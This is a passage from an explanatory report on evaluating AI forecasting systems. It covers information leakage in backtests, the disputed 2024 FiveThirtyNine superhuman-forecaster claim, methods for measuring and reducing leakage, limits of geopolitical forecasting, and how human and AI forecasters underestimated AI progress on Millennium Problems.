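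Questions that researchers write from old news reports have a worse problem, since reporters mostly cover things that happened. In 2025 Dai, Teehan and Ren published a dataset of such questions, one of which is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. No one would have asked this beforehand, and a model can guess that the answer is "yes" from how specific the question is. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions like this, though they say this judgment is subjective.

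They also measured how accurately a forecaster could answer using only such clues. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions in each dataset and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news. The model couldn't know about the events, so it could learn only from the wording. It got about 80% of Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote before the events, it got 55% and 59%. Adding altered versions of each question that resolve the other way removes some of the bias, but the questions remain oddly specific.

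Datasets built from news reports also omit some questions that a forecaster could reasonably have faced. If a company closed in early 2025, few journalists wrote about its prospects for the rest of the year, so the dataset lacks questions about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster asked such a question in 2024 might have got it badly wrong.

### Human forecasts in the training data

When researchers compare a model with a crowd, the model may have been trained on the crowd's forecasts. People on Manifold have been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and many have publicly explained their reasons. The training data of a 2024 model could have included both the odds and the arguments. If the model then matches the crowd, it may only be reproducing the crowd's forecasts.

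In a backtest, copying the crowd can also be leakage, because the model may have seen the crowd's forecast from months after the simulated date, when the outcome was nearly certain. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market price from the simulated date and scoring only its improvement on that price. This removes the advantage of having seen more forecasts than other models, but a model that has seen later forecasts still has an advantage.

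Training a model on past forecasting questions can also cause leakage, because each outcome teaches it about the world. A model trained on the result of a presidential election can use it to answer a question about the winning party's primary that comes later in training. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but it teaches the model to predict only a short time ahead, because the model has always been trained on what happened just before the next question.

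### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

Several of these problems arose together in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Its developers, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), described it in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* as better than experienced human forecasters and about as good as crowds of them. They argued that the bot was superhuman because crowds mostly are. They presented it as a reply to Nate Silver, who had said that such a system was 15 or 20 years away. They also suggested that it could help policymakers reduce bias in their decisions.

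The bot used GPT-4o to write search queries, read the articles, and list reasons for and against the event. GPT-4o then weighed the reasons, allowed for the negativity of news reports, and gave a probability after a final check. The developers tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff, and let it read only articles that appeared to predate each forecast. It reached 87.7% accuracy, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

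Even without leakage, this would have been a tie. The announcement does not define accuracy, but if it means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the lead was about one question out of 177. That measure also treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one, so it barely tests how good the probabilities were. According to FutureSearch, the bot beat the crowd only after the developers adjusted its forecasts, without making the same adjustment to the crowd's.

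Commenters quickly raised objections about leakage under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. One of the test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code did check when an article had last changed, but doubted that the labels it used were accurate. Another commenter pointed out that even perfect copies of old pages would not solve the ranking problem.

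Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier backtest, then ran the bot's own code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat someone who always answers 50%. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one test question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the model also seemed to have information about an earthquake in November.

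The rerun is good evidence that the original score was too high, but it doesn't show which leak was responsible. Halawi reused the bot's search code, so leaked articles could have helped it in the rerun too. The difference is therefore more likely to come from outcomes the model learned in training, or from the choice of the original 177 questions. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before relying on it, and Halawi, who built a rival system, was not a neutral judge.

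The bot also did poorly on simple tests that don't require knowing the outcomes. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 and only 30% before 2040. It gave Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras, a 35% chance of having 1,000 residents in 2027 and the same chance of having 100,000 in 2028.

A Metaculus employee invited the Center for AI Safety to enter the bot in the live tournament and offered to pay for its use of the models. In mid-2025, the best bots there were still well behind the professionals, and *AI forecasting in 2026* contrasts that record with the papers that claimed parity based on backtests. The bots that matched the professionals in 2026 ran on much newer models, so their results do not support the 2024 claim.

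## Measuring leakage and building cleaner tests

Halawi's rerun of FiveThirtyNine could not show how much of the bot's original score came from leakage. Researchers have since looked for ways to measure leakage, so that they can correct a backtest instead of discarding it. Others have built tests with less leakage.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later ones. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the checker concludes that it remembers some of the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie of Northwestern University tested this reasoning on questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen. They gave five leading models ForecastBench market questions that resolved at least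 30 days after each model's own cutoff, split each model's questions by date, and measured how much the model improved on the crowd's Brier score in each half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four for leakage.

The explanation is recency. If a model's training data ends in March, it covers recent polls, negotiations and troop movements that help forecast events in April, but this information is out of date by October. Using it is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage. For example, the gap of about 0.13 that Li, Wang and colleagues found between older and newer Metaculus questions may be partly due to recency.

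Zhang and Stadie proved that more data of this kind can't show how much of a model's score comes from leakage. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff. Without leaked information, its score might also have been 0.12, or it might have been 0.20, with leakage improving it by 0.08. The forecasts and outcomes would be the same in both cases. Scores from after the cutoff don't help, because recency can change the leak-free score over time.

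Under the theorem, the gain from leakage in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, however many questions the researchers add. If we assume that the model without leakage would do at least as well as someone who always answers 50%, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.13. The top of that range is still five times the gap between the public and the superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 round. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, since leakage can raise the model's score on old questions that it would otherwise have forecast poorly.

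### How much a leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a leak improves the score on a single question. They assume that leaked information pulls the honest forecast some fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. If *w* is 0, the model learned nothing, and if *w* is 1, it knows the answer. Let *b*₀ be the Brier score of the honest forecast. The pull shrinks the error to (1 − *w*) of its original size, so the Brier score becomes (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the gain is

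*b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*).

If an event happens, a 30% forecast made without leaked information has a Brier score of 0.49, so a leak could improve the score by at most 0.49. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops to 0.1225. That is an improvement of 0.3675, or 75% of the maximum. Moving the forecast only a tenth of the way still gives 19% of the maximum improvement.

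Leaks also improve scores far more when the outcome is surprising. If a system would have forecast 95% without a leak and the event happened, even perfect knowledge of the answer improves its Brier score by only 0.0025. If it would have given a coup a 5% chance and the coup happened, a leak that moves the forecast a tenth of the way to 100% improves the score by 0.17, about 70 times as much. The share of questions with leaks is therefore a poor guide to how much they distort a backtest. A backtest will most exaggerate a system's skill on the unexpected events that officials most want warning of.

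Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same general text and on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document about a question improved the score on that question by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overstated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model moved less towards the outcome. The test covers one model that learned the outcomes in an extra round of training, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary training.

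### Two ways to estimate leakage

Since scores alone can't separate leakage from recency, an auditor needs a reference from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff. The effect of recency fades gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error at that date points to leakage. Li, Wang and colleagues found such a rise at the cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

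The method assumes that accuracy without leakage would have changed smoothly across the training cutoff. It also needs the correct cutoff date, and published dates can be wrong by months. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, not over the whole backtest. The jump is too small if some events were practically settled before they formally resolved, or if the training data includes little from its last few weeks. The jump can also be too large. In the experiment with planted leaks, it was 0.052, while the true average gain was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse.

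The other reference is a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control's change of 0.03 is the effect of recency, so the other 0.05 is leakage, and the audited model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.17. The models can differ in accuracy, but the method assumes that recency affects them equally. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5, they got an apparent leak of 0.055. With GPT-5, a better match, they found no significant leak. A weak model makes little use of recent knowledge, so using it as the control makes the stronger model's recency effect look like leakage.

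The two methods found little leakage in leading models. None of four models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with two control models. Five models that looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant leakage when Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the control. But these tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more, so they could have missed a leak twice as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

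The exception was GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 made before the outcomes were known, which makes them a clean reference. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 questions came before the cutoff, and with the other control models, the jump was only 0.034, which was not significant. Jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048. This is good evidence of some leakage, but the size is uncertain.

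Zhang and Stadie conclude that backtests are worth keeping if they come with one sound reference. Stadie also worked on Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, whose published results rest mainly on backtests.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, compared modern models with a different baseline, small models trained only on text from before fixed dates. They gave each model a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. Models whose training text ended too early to include the answer still scored up to 0.64 on the area under the curve, where guessing gives 0.5, because they associated certain periods with strong or weak growth. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than this baseline, so they had probably memorized some relevant information.

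Yet that memory did not measurably improve the modern models' contribution to GDP forecasts. The estimated gains were a few percent, and the data were sufficient to detect only error reductions of about 9% to 13% or larger. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing memory directly, because comparing forecast accuracy requires more data than most economic series provide.

### Checking a forecast claim by claim

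Other audits check the model's written reasoning for leaks. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits each explanation into single factual claims and searches for the earliest date on which each claim was public. It then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to measure how much each one moves the forecast. If three claims move a forecast by 20, 10 and 10 points, and one of the 10-point claims became public only after the forecast date, then leaked information makes up 25% of the reasoning that drove the forecast.

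They applied this measure to three models and 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Share of influential reasoning based on later information | Questions resolved before the models' cutoffs | Questions resolved after them |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1.0% to 5.2% | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| Date-filtered search | 4.7% to 13.1% | 16.7% to 18.5% |
| Date-filtered search with claim checks | 0.8% to 1.8% | 2.7% to 4.2% |

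The models could not have memorized the outcomes of the newer questions, so nearly all the leakage on those questions came from search results that had passed the date filter. The last row shows a system that checks every claim, searches again if a claim postdates the cutoff, and writes the final forecast using only approved claims. On the older questions, it cut leakage by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search. The Brier score worsened by 0.003 to 0.015, and some of that loss may come from removing leaks that had improved the forecasts.

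Checking written claims works well for catching leaked articles but poorly for catching memory, because Li, Wang and colleagues found that models can use remembered outcomes without mentioning them. The model that produces the final forecast can also still use what it remembers, whatever claims it receives.

### Frozen collections of web pages

FutureSearch saves web pages before the questions resolve, so that later changes to the web don't affect the test. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) paired each of several hundred questions with tens of thousands of saved pages, and the results were comparable to those of live forecasts. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), had 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, and could detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score between two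 systems.

This precision is the main advantage. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a run of 1,907 questions takes hours and costs about $2,000, and every system gets the same questions and pages. In one comparison, the company's own forecaster beat the best single model by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. The 99 shared questions in a Metaculus round were too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

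Saved pages solve only part of the search problem. FutureSearch's tool runs each query on today's Google, removes every result it has no saved copy of, and writes new previews from the saved text. The old pages still appear in the order Google ranks them now, which can give clues about what happened.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids leakage from the live web by building its own search index of 7.36 million news articles and blocking all web access. Articles enter the index day by day over a simulated 88-day period. A forecaster can read news from 141 sources but can't look up a court filing or government database that the collection lacks.

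Frozen pages don't prevent leakage from a model's training data, and this problem returns with each new model. The third edition of Bench to the Future has 2,386 questions with forecast dates in late April and May 2026. Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026, was the most accurate single model, scoring 0.120 against 0.132 for Claude Opus 4.8 (lower is better). FutureSearch checked for leakage in several ways before publishing the result.

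- It asked the model about six events from April and May 2026, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and the model got all six wrong.
- The model's lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff.
- It made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models.
- In its biggest wins, the sources that mattered all predated the forecast date.

These checks make large-scale leakage unlikely, but each has gaps. A model that remembered a third of such events would miss all six about 9% of the time. The comparison by resolution date is a version of the before-and-after check, so it can't rule out leakage by itself. A model can also use an outcome without citing it. FutureSearch acknowledges that Opus 5's more recent knowledge may have helped it search better, and advises readers to consider models' cutoffs when comparing them. The company's own entry,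 which ranks first, also uses Opus 5.

### Filters over live search

The alternative is to let the forecasting model search today's web but remove late information before the model reads it, which keeps the breadth of real research. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) first applies the search engine's date filter, set to the day before the question resolved. A second language model then reads each result and drops it if it mentions anything after that date. This second model sees neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favour evidence for the correct answer.

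GPT-6.1 Sol then examined 10,000 of the results that had passed and flagged 137 (1.37%) as containing later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. That is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among the unflagged results, so the true total could be as high as about 1.7%.

The share of forecasts affected by leaks is higher than the share of search results that contain them, because each forecast draws on several results. For the four models that Ma and colleagues studied more closely, about seven results per forecast passed the filter. If leaks were spread randomly across results, about 9% of forecasts would include at least one. The share would be lower if leaks were clustered on a few questions, and not every leaked fact reveals the answer.

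When Ma and colleagues ran those four models with the date filter alone, scores rose by 12.65 to 16.35 points on a 100-point scale where random guessing earns about 34. All 27 model set-ups in the main test scored within 11 points of one another, so the search rules mattered more than the choice of model. But the rise doesn't measure leakage alone, because the second filter kept only about two-fifths of the results and also dropped harmless ones, such as schedules of future events. In one case it mistakenly dated a September 2025 page after April 2026 and removed it.

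A correct filter can still let an answer through if the question's dates are wrong. One question asked for the top three finishers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and had a recorded resolution date of 8 June. The filter allowed anything published up to 7 June, and by then a report had named all three.

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give their filter the answer to each question so that it can remove anything that states or strongly implies it. Scores were 25 to 37 points lower than with the open web. Giving the filter the answer catches more leaks but can make the test harder than real forecasting. If an article correctly predicted in March that a government would fall in May, the filter may remove it and leave only the articles that were wrong.

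Builders can also prepare the evidence in advance. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to collect news about each question and two others, built on different companies' models, to check it. It keeps an item only if both checkers agree that it is real and on when it became public. Specialists in finance, weather, energy and geopolitics examined 500 items. Without the checks, 43 items (8.6%) contained information from after the forecast date. With them, 8 did (1.6%), though given the sample size the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 3.1%. Five of those eight were only a day late, which matters little for a forecast a week ahead but could reveal the answer to a question about the next day's vote. The checks also raised the share of correct publication dates from 61% to 81%.

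Murphy's system combines date filters, a model that screens results and a block on the sites used to resolve questions. It has a similar leak rate. A second model flagged 1.5% of the remaining results, though Murphy reports no human check of that figure.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents a benchmark that combines an offline archive with screened live search and can generate new questions for any past date as models' cutoffs advance. The best three systems slightly beat the market on 54 Polymarket questions. In *ForecastGym*, which uses search results saved before the outcomes were known, every model trailed the market. The two tests used different questions and systems, so leakage is only one possible reason for the difference.

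### What each design can certify

| Design | What its builders can certify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pages, such as Bench to the Future | Every system can use the same pages, saved before the outcome | The model's memory, and hints from today's search ranking |
| Filtered live search, such as *OracleProto* | A measured share of results with later facts | Memory, ranking, and useful evidence lost to the filter |
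| Cross-checked news, such as *LEAF* | A leak rate that human experts have checked | Memory, and items with wrong dates |
| Results saved live, such as *ForecastGym* | Both the pages and their ranking predate the outcome | Memory, for any model trained after the questions opened |
| Live test | No outcome exists for the model to remember or find | Whether the result would hold on other questions or in another period |

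All four kinds of backtest depend on what the model learned in training, which outside researchers can't inspect. A live test avoids this problem. Differences in how recent the models' knowledge is also stop being a flaw in the comparison, because fresher knowledge is a real advantage in forecasting next month's events, and an agency would benefit from it too.

Backtests are more reliable for comparing two scaffolds around the same model than for comparing two models, because the model's memory is the same in both cases. Even then, a new prompt may score better only because it draws out more of what the model remembers. FutureSearch says that developers who keep adjusting a system to one benchmark can overfit it to that benchmark's questions. It uses backtests to choose between versions and treats live tournaments as the real test. According to FutureSearch's results page, its forecaster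 ranks first on its own benchmark, came second in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, and ranks 32nd of 588 entries on ForecastBench.

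## The record on geopolitics, AI progress and AI policy

An overall forecasting score averages results on sports, share prices, elections and wars, so it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting any one of them. In *ForecastGym*, for example, the models were almost as accurate as the market price on sport, and most of their shortfall came from other subjects.

### Small samples on politics and war

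In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the professionals answered only about six questions per category. With so few questions, the 95% interval for a category's average would extend about 19 points each way, nearly as much as the bots' largest losing margin, in mid-2025. A geopolitics score from one round would therefore be too imprecise to tell whether the bots matched the professionals or were far behind.

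In summer 2026 Alexander thought the best bots were very slightly better than the best human forecasters on finance and very slightly worse on everything else. His evidence on finance includes Metaculus's Market Pulse competition, in which a bot from the company Preseen beat every human entrant. On politics he relies mainly on the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty questions a season across all subjects, including who will win Nepal's elections and whether the US will attack Iran.

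De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. He had thought people had an advantage because they knew from experience how things tend to go, but he now thinks they often rely on judgment because full research would take too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. These examples show how a bot could do well on political questions, but they don't measure how accurate its forecasts were.

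Backtests offer larger samples, but they are least reliable on politics, because models are especially likely to have memorized the outcomes of elections and wars. Bridgewater's backtest of 322 markets on politics, economics and technology is the most relevant to officials, and its system trailed the market price by 0.015. An older example is MIRAI, a 2024 benchmark built on GDELT, a database of world events that software compiles from news reports. LLM agents had to predict what kinds of event, such as a threat or a diplomatic visit, would occur between two countries on a given date in November 2023. They could write code to search earlier events and articles. The task was hard for the models of the time, including GPT-4o. Current models' training data covers the outcomes, so MIRAI is now mainly of historical interest.

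Much of the research on AI forecasting is about other subjects. Xu and colleagues' survey of LLM forecasting agents has categories for finance, weather, health, energy, operations, and general methods and benchmarks, but none for geopolitics.

### Conflict counts and sudden breaks

ForecastBench's live conflict questions come from ACLED's event counts. One template, used for the question about riots in the Philippines, asks whether a country's 30-day count will exceed its recent average, and much of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a country has two riots a month for eleven months and 38 in the twelfth. The average is five, so the answer is "no" in eleven months out of twelve. A forecaster who knows only this pattern and always answers 8% gets an average Brier score of 0.076. That score is low, which is good, even though the forecaster gave the same 8% in the month when riots surged.

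A second template covers much larger jumps. The count must exceed ten times the sum of the average and one. For the country above, the threshold is 60 riots, so the question would resolve "no" even in the month with 38. Almost every such question resolves "no", and a forecaster gains little by working out which few will resolve "yes".

Average scores barely reflect skill at anticipating breaks with the status quo. Suppose 100 countries face some risk of a coup this year and two have one. A forecaster who gives every country 2% gets an average Brier score of 0.0196. Another gives 30% to ten countries, including both that have coups, and 1% to the rest, and scores 0.0171. The second score is only 0.0025 better, but the second forecaster has given a foreign ministry a list of ten countries to watch that includes both that have coups. The 30% probabilities are too high, since only two of the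 ten countries have coups, but that is a separate problem of calibration on rare events.

VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, provides a comparison that doesn't use language models. It publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for grid squares about 55 km across. Its statistical models are trained on past fighting and on political and economic data. Recent violence is the best single predictor of more violence, so models of this kind are better at forecasting how a current war will continue than at predicting a new war in a peaceful country.

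VIEWS would be a useful baseline for LLM forecasters because it costs little to run, covers every country each month and doesn't rely on interpreting news, which LLMs can misread. But VIEWS forecasts deaths as recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, while ForecastBench's questions are about the number of events in ACLED, including riots in which nobody dies. A fair comparison would use one data source for both and score outbreaks separately from continuing wars.

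### Does geopolitical forecasting have a low ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI, however capable it becomes, will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the passage that Alexander quotes, they attribute this to "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody can predict because chance decides it. They think trained people are already close to that limit.

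The Brier score makes the argument more precise. If an event's true probability on the available evidence is *q* and a forecaster gives it *f*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If the leading candidate's true chance of winning an election is 60%, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.24, and one who is off by 10 points has an expected score of 0.25. Even a perfect AI system could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01 on average.

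For an AI system to beat superforecasters by 0.01 on average, the superforecasters' probabilities must typically be at least 10 points from the best possible ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim therefore depends on how large trained teams' errors are. Nobody can observe the best possible probability, *q*, for a single election, so those errors can be measured only when another forecaster does better.

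One weakness in the argument is that *q* depends on the evidence. Over the two weeks of *ForecastGym*, the market's Brier score fell from 0.215 to 0.176 as news arrived, so part of the error that looked irreducible on the first day could be reduced. A system that reads every regional newspaper and election notice could have better evidence than a team of ten people. But people can use such tools too, and Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with people who have them.

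The results from 2026 fit their prediction so far. The best bots matched the Metaculus Pros, who use AI tools and work as a team, but did not surpass them. The bots closed most of the gap by spring 2026 and gained almost nothing more by summer. A ceiling near the human level would produce that pattern, but so would steady progress with a noisy measurement, since the summer score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

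Alexander expects the evidence to become clear within a year and decisive within two. Metaculus estimates that leading models without special software gain about 0.9 points a month. If the bot team gained on the Pros at that rate for a year, it would lead by about 11 points, and a single round of 99 questions would easily be enough to detect that lead. A test on geopolitics alone would need about 22 questions to have a good chance of detecting it, which at six per round would take four rounds, or more than a year. If the bots' lead stays at a point or two, the contests will not be able to distinguish it from a tie for many years.

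### The Millennium problem forecasts

Human and AI forecasters have both substantially underestimated AI progress. On 19 November 2026 Alexander wrote that top human and AI superforecasters had said that summer that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. The Millennium Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Alexander doesn't identify the forecasters or the question, so the resolution criteria for the 5% forecast are unknown. Other forecasts on the subject can be traced, and their criteria differ.

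The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert put it at 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Experts and superforecasters both put it at about 20% by 2030, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel. Metaculus asked for a date instead in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Todd (2026) collects other forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

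| Forecaster | Forecast | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 (median) | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Problem |
| Experts on the panel, 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solves or substantially assists, and the Clay Institute recognises the solution |
| Mayland, on the same question | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 | The same |
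| 17 forecasters on Metaculus, June 2026 | December 2035 (median) | AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | AI solves a Millennium Problem |
| Superforecasters that Alexander cites, summer 2026 | 5% in 2026 | Not known |

Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. That is higher than most of the other figures, probably because it concerns only who will solve the next problem and is not due to resolve until the end of 2034.

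The event came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Chivers reported the announcement that day in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

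Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. The proof was the second event of 2026 to contradict the 5% forecast in its ordinary meaning.

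Whether these proofs count depends on each question's wording. For the expert panel, "solved" means that the Clay Institute has recognised the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. No proof from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed the rule and put the probability for 2027 at 2%, which will probably earn him a nearly perfect score even though, in everyday terms, a problem was solved in 2026. He points out that the Poincaré conjecture, the first Millennium Problem solved, took seven years from publication to recognition.

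The Metaculus question has a different obstacle because it requires the AI to have worked independently. By his own account, Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof before it outpaced him. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents, though they did not contribute as subject experts. The panel's standard, "substantially assist", is easier to meet. It requires five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without the AI. The same proof could therefore count as "yes" on one question and "no" on another, and be open to dispute on a third.

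Just before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their entries up to date, so the crowd's actual expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

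Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Even the crowd's out-of-date median of 2035 implies a chance of a little under 1% for any 40-day window, if the daily chance is constant. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a forecast of 1% would have scored about 300 points better than 0.05%. In a later review, Claude concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence that the event might already have happened. An analyst's question can also give an LLM forecaster information, since people tend to ask about unlikely events when something has prompted them.

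### Why forecasts of AI progress were too low

When a single event given a 5% chance happens, it is weak evidence about forecasting accuracy, because one in twenty such events should happen. Todd's comparison of forecasts with outcomes over 18 months is stronger evidence.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
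| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
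| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table shows. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who read a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have forecast well.

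In early 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem, which press reports later suggested was Navier-Stokes. A rival solved it about 20 months after his statement. Mayland weighed this statement most heavily and described his task as deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person". He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and thought other panellists might not have seen the statement or might have given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules.

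Todd gives two explanations for his errors, both about how to extend a trend. The first is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends.

The second is that he didn't fully allow for growth by doubling. A benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% in six months should next go to about 8%, then 16% and 32%. Someone who instead adds two points every six months expects only 10% two years after the score was 2%. The doubling eventually stops, because no score can exceed 100%.

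Under the first explanation, the long list of misses is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. If one trend drives benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue, a forecaster who bets on the average of two trends will miss all of them in the same direction, so the misses are closer to one error than to five. Alexander reports that some experts don't think AI poses a special forecasting problem.

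Forecasters were wrong by decades about mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. Mayland also considered the historical rate, which was one solution among problems that had been open for about a hundred years on average. Base rates like this usually help forecasters because most things stay as they are, but this one reflected how fast human mathematicians work, so it stopped being relevant when a company could run 10,000 agents on one problem.

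Forecasters also underestimated AI forecasters. Alexander reported that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot won.

### Forecasts that were too high

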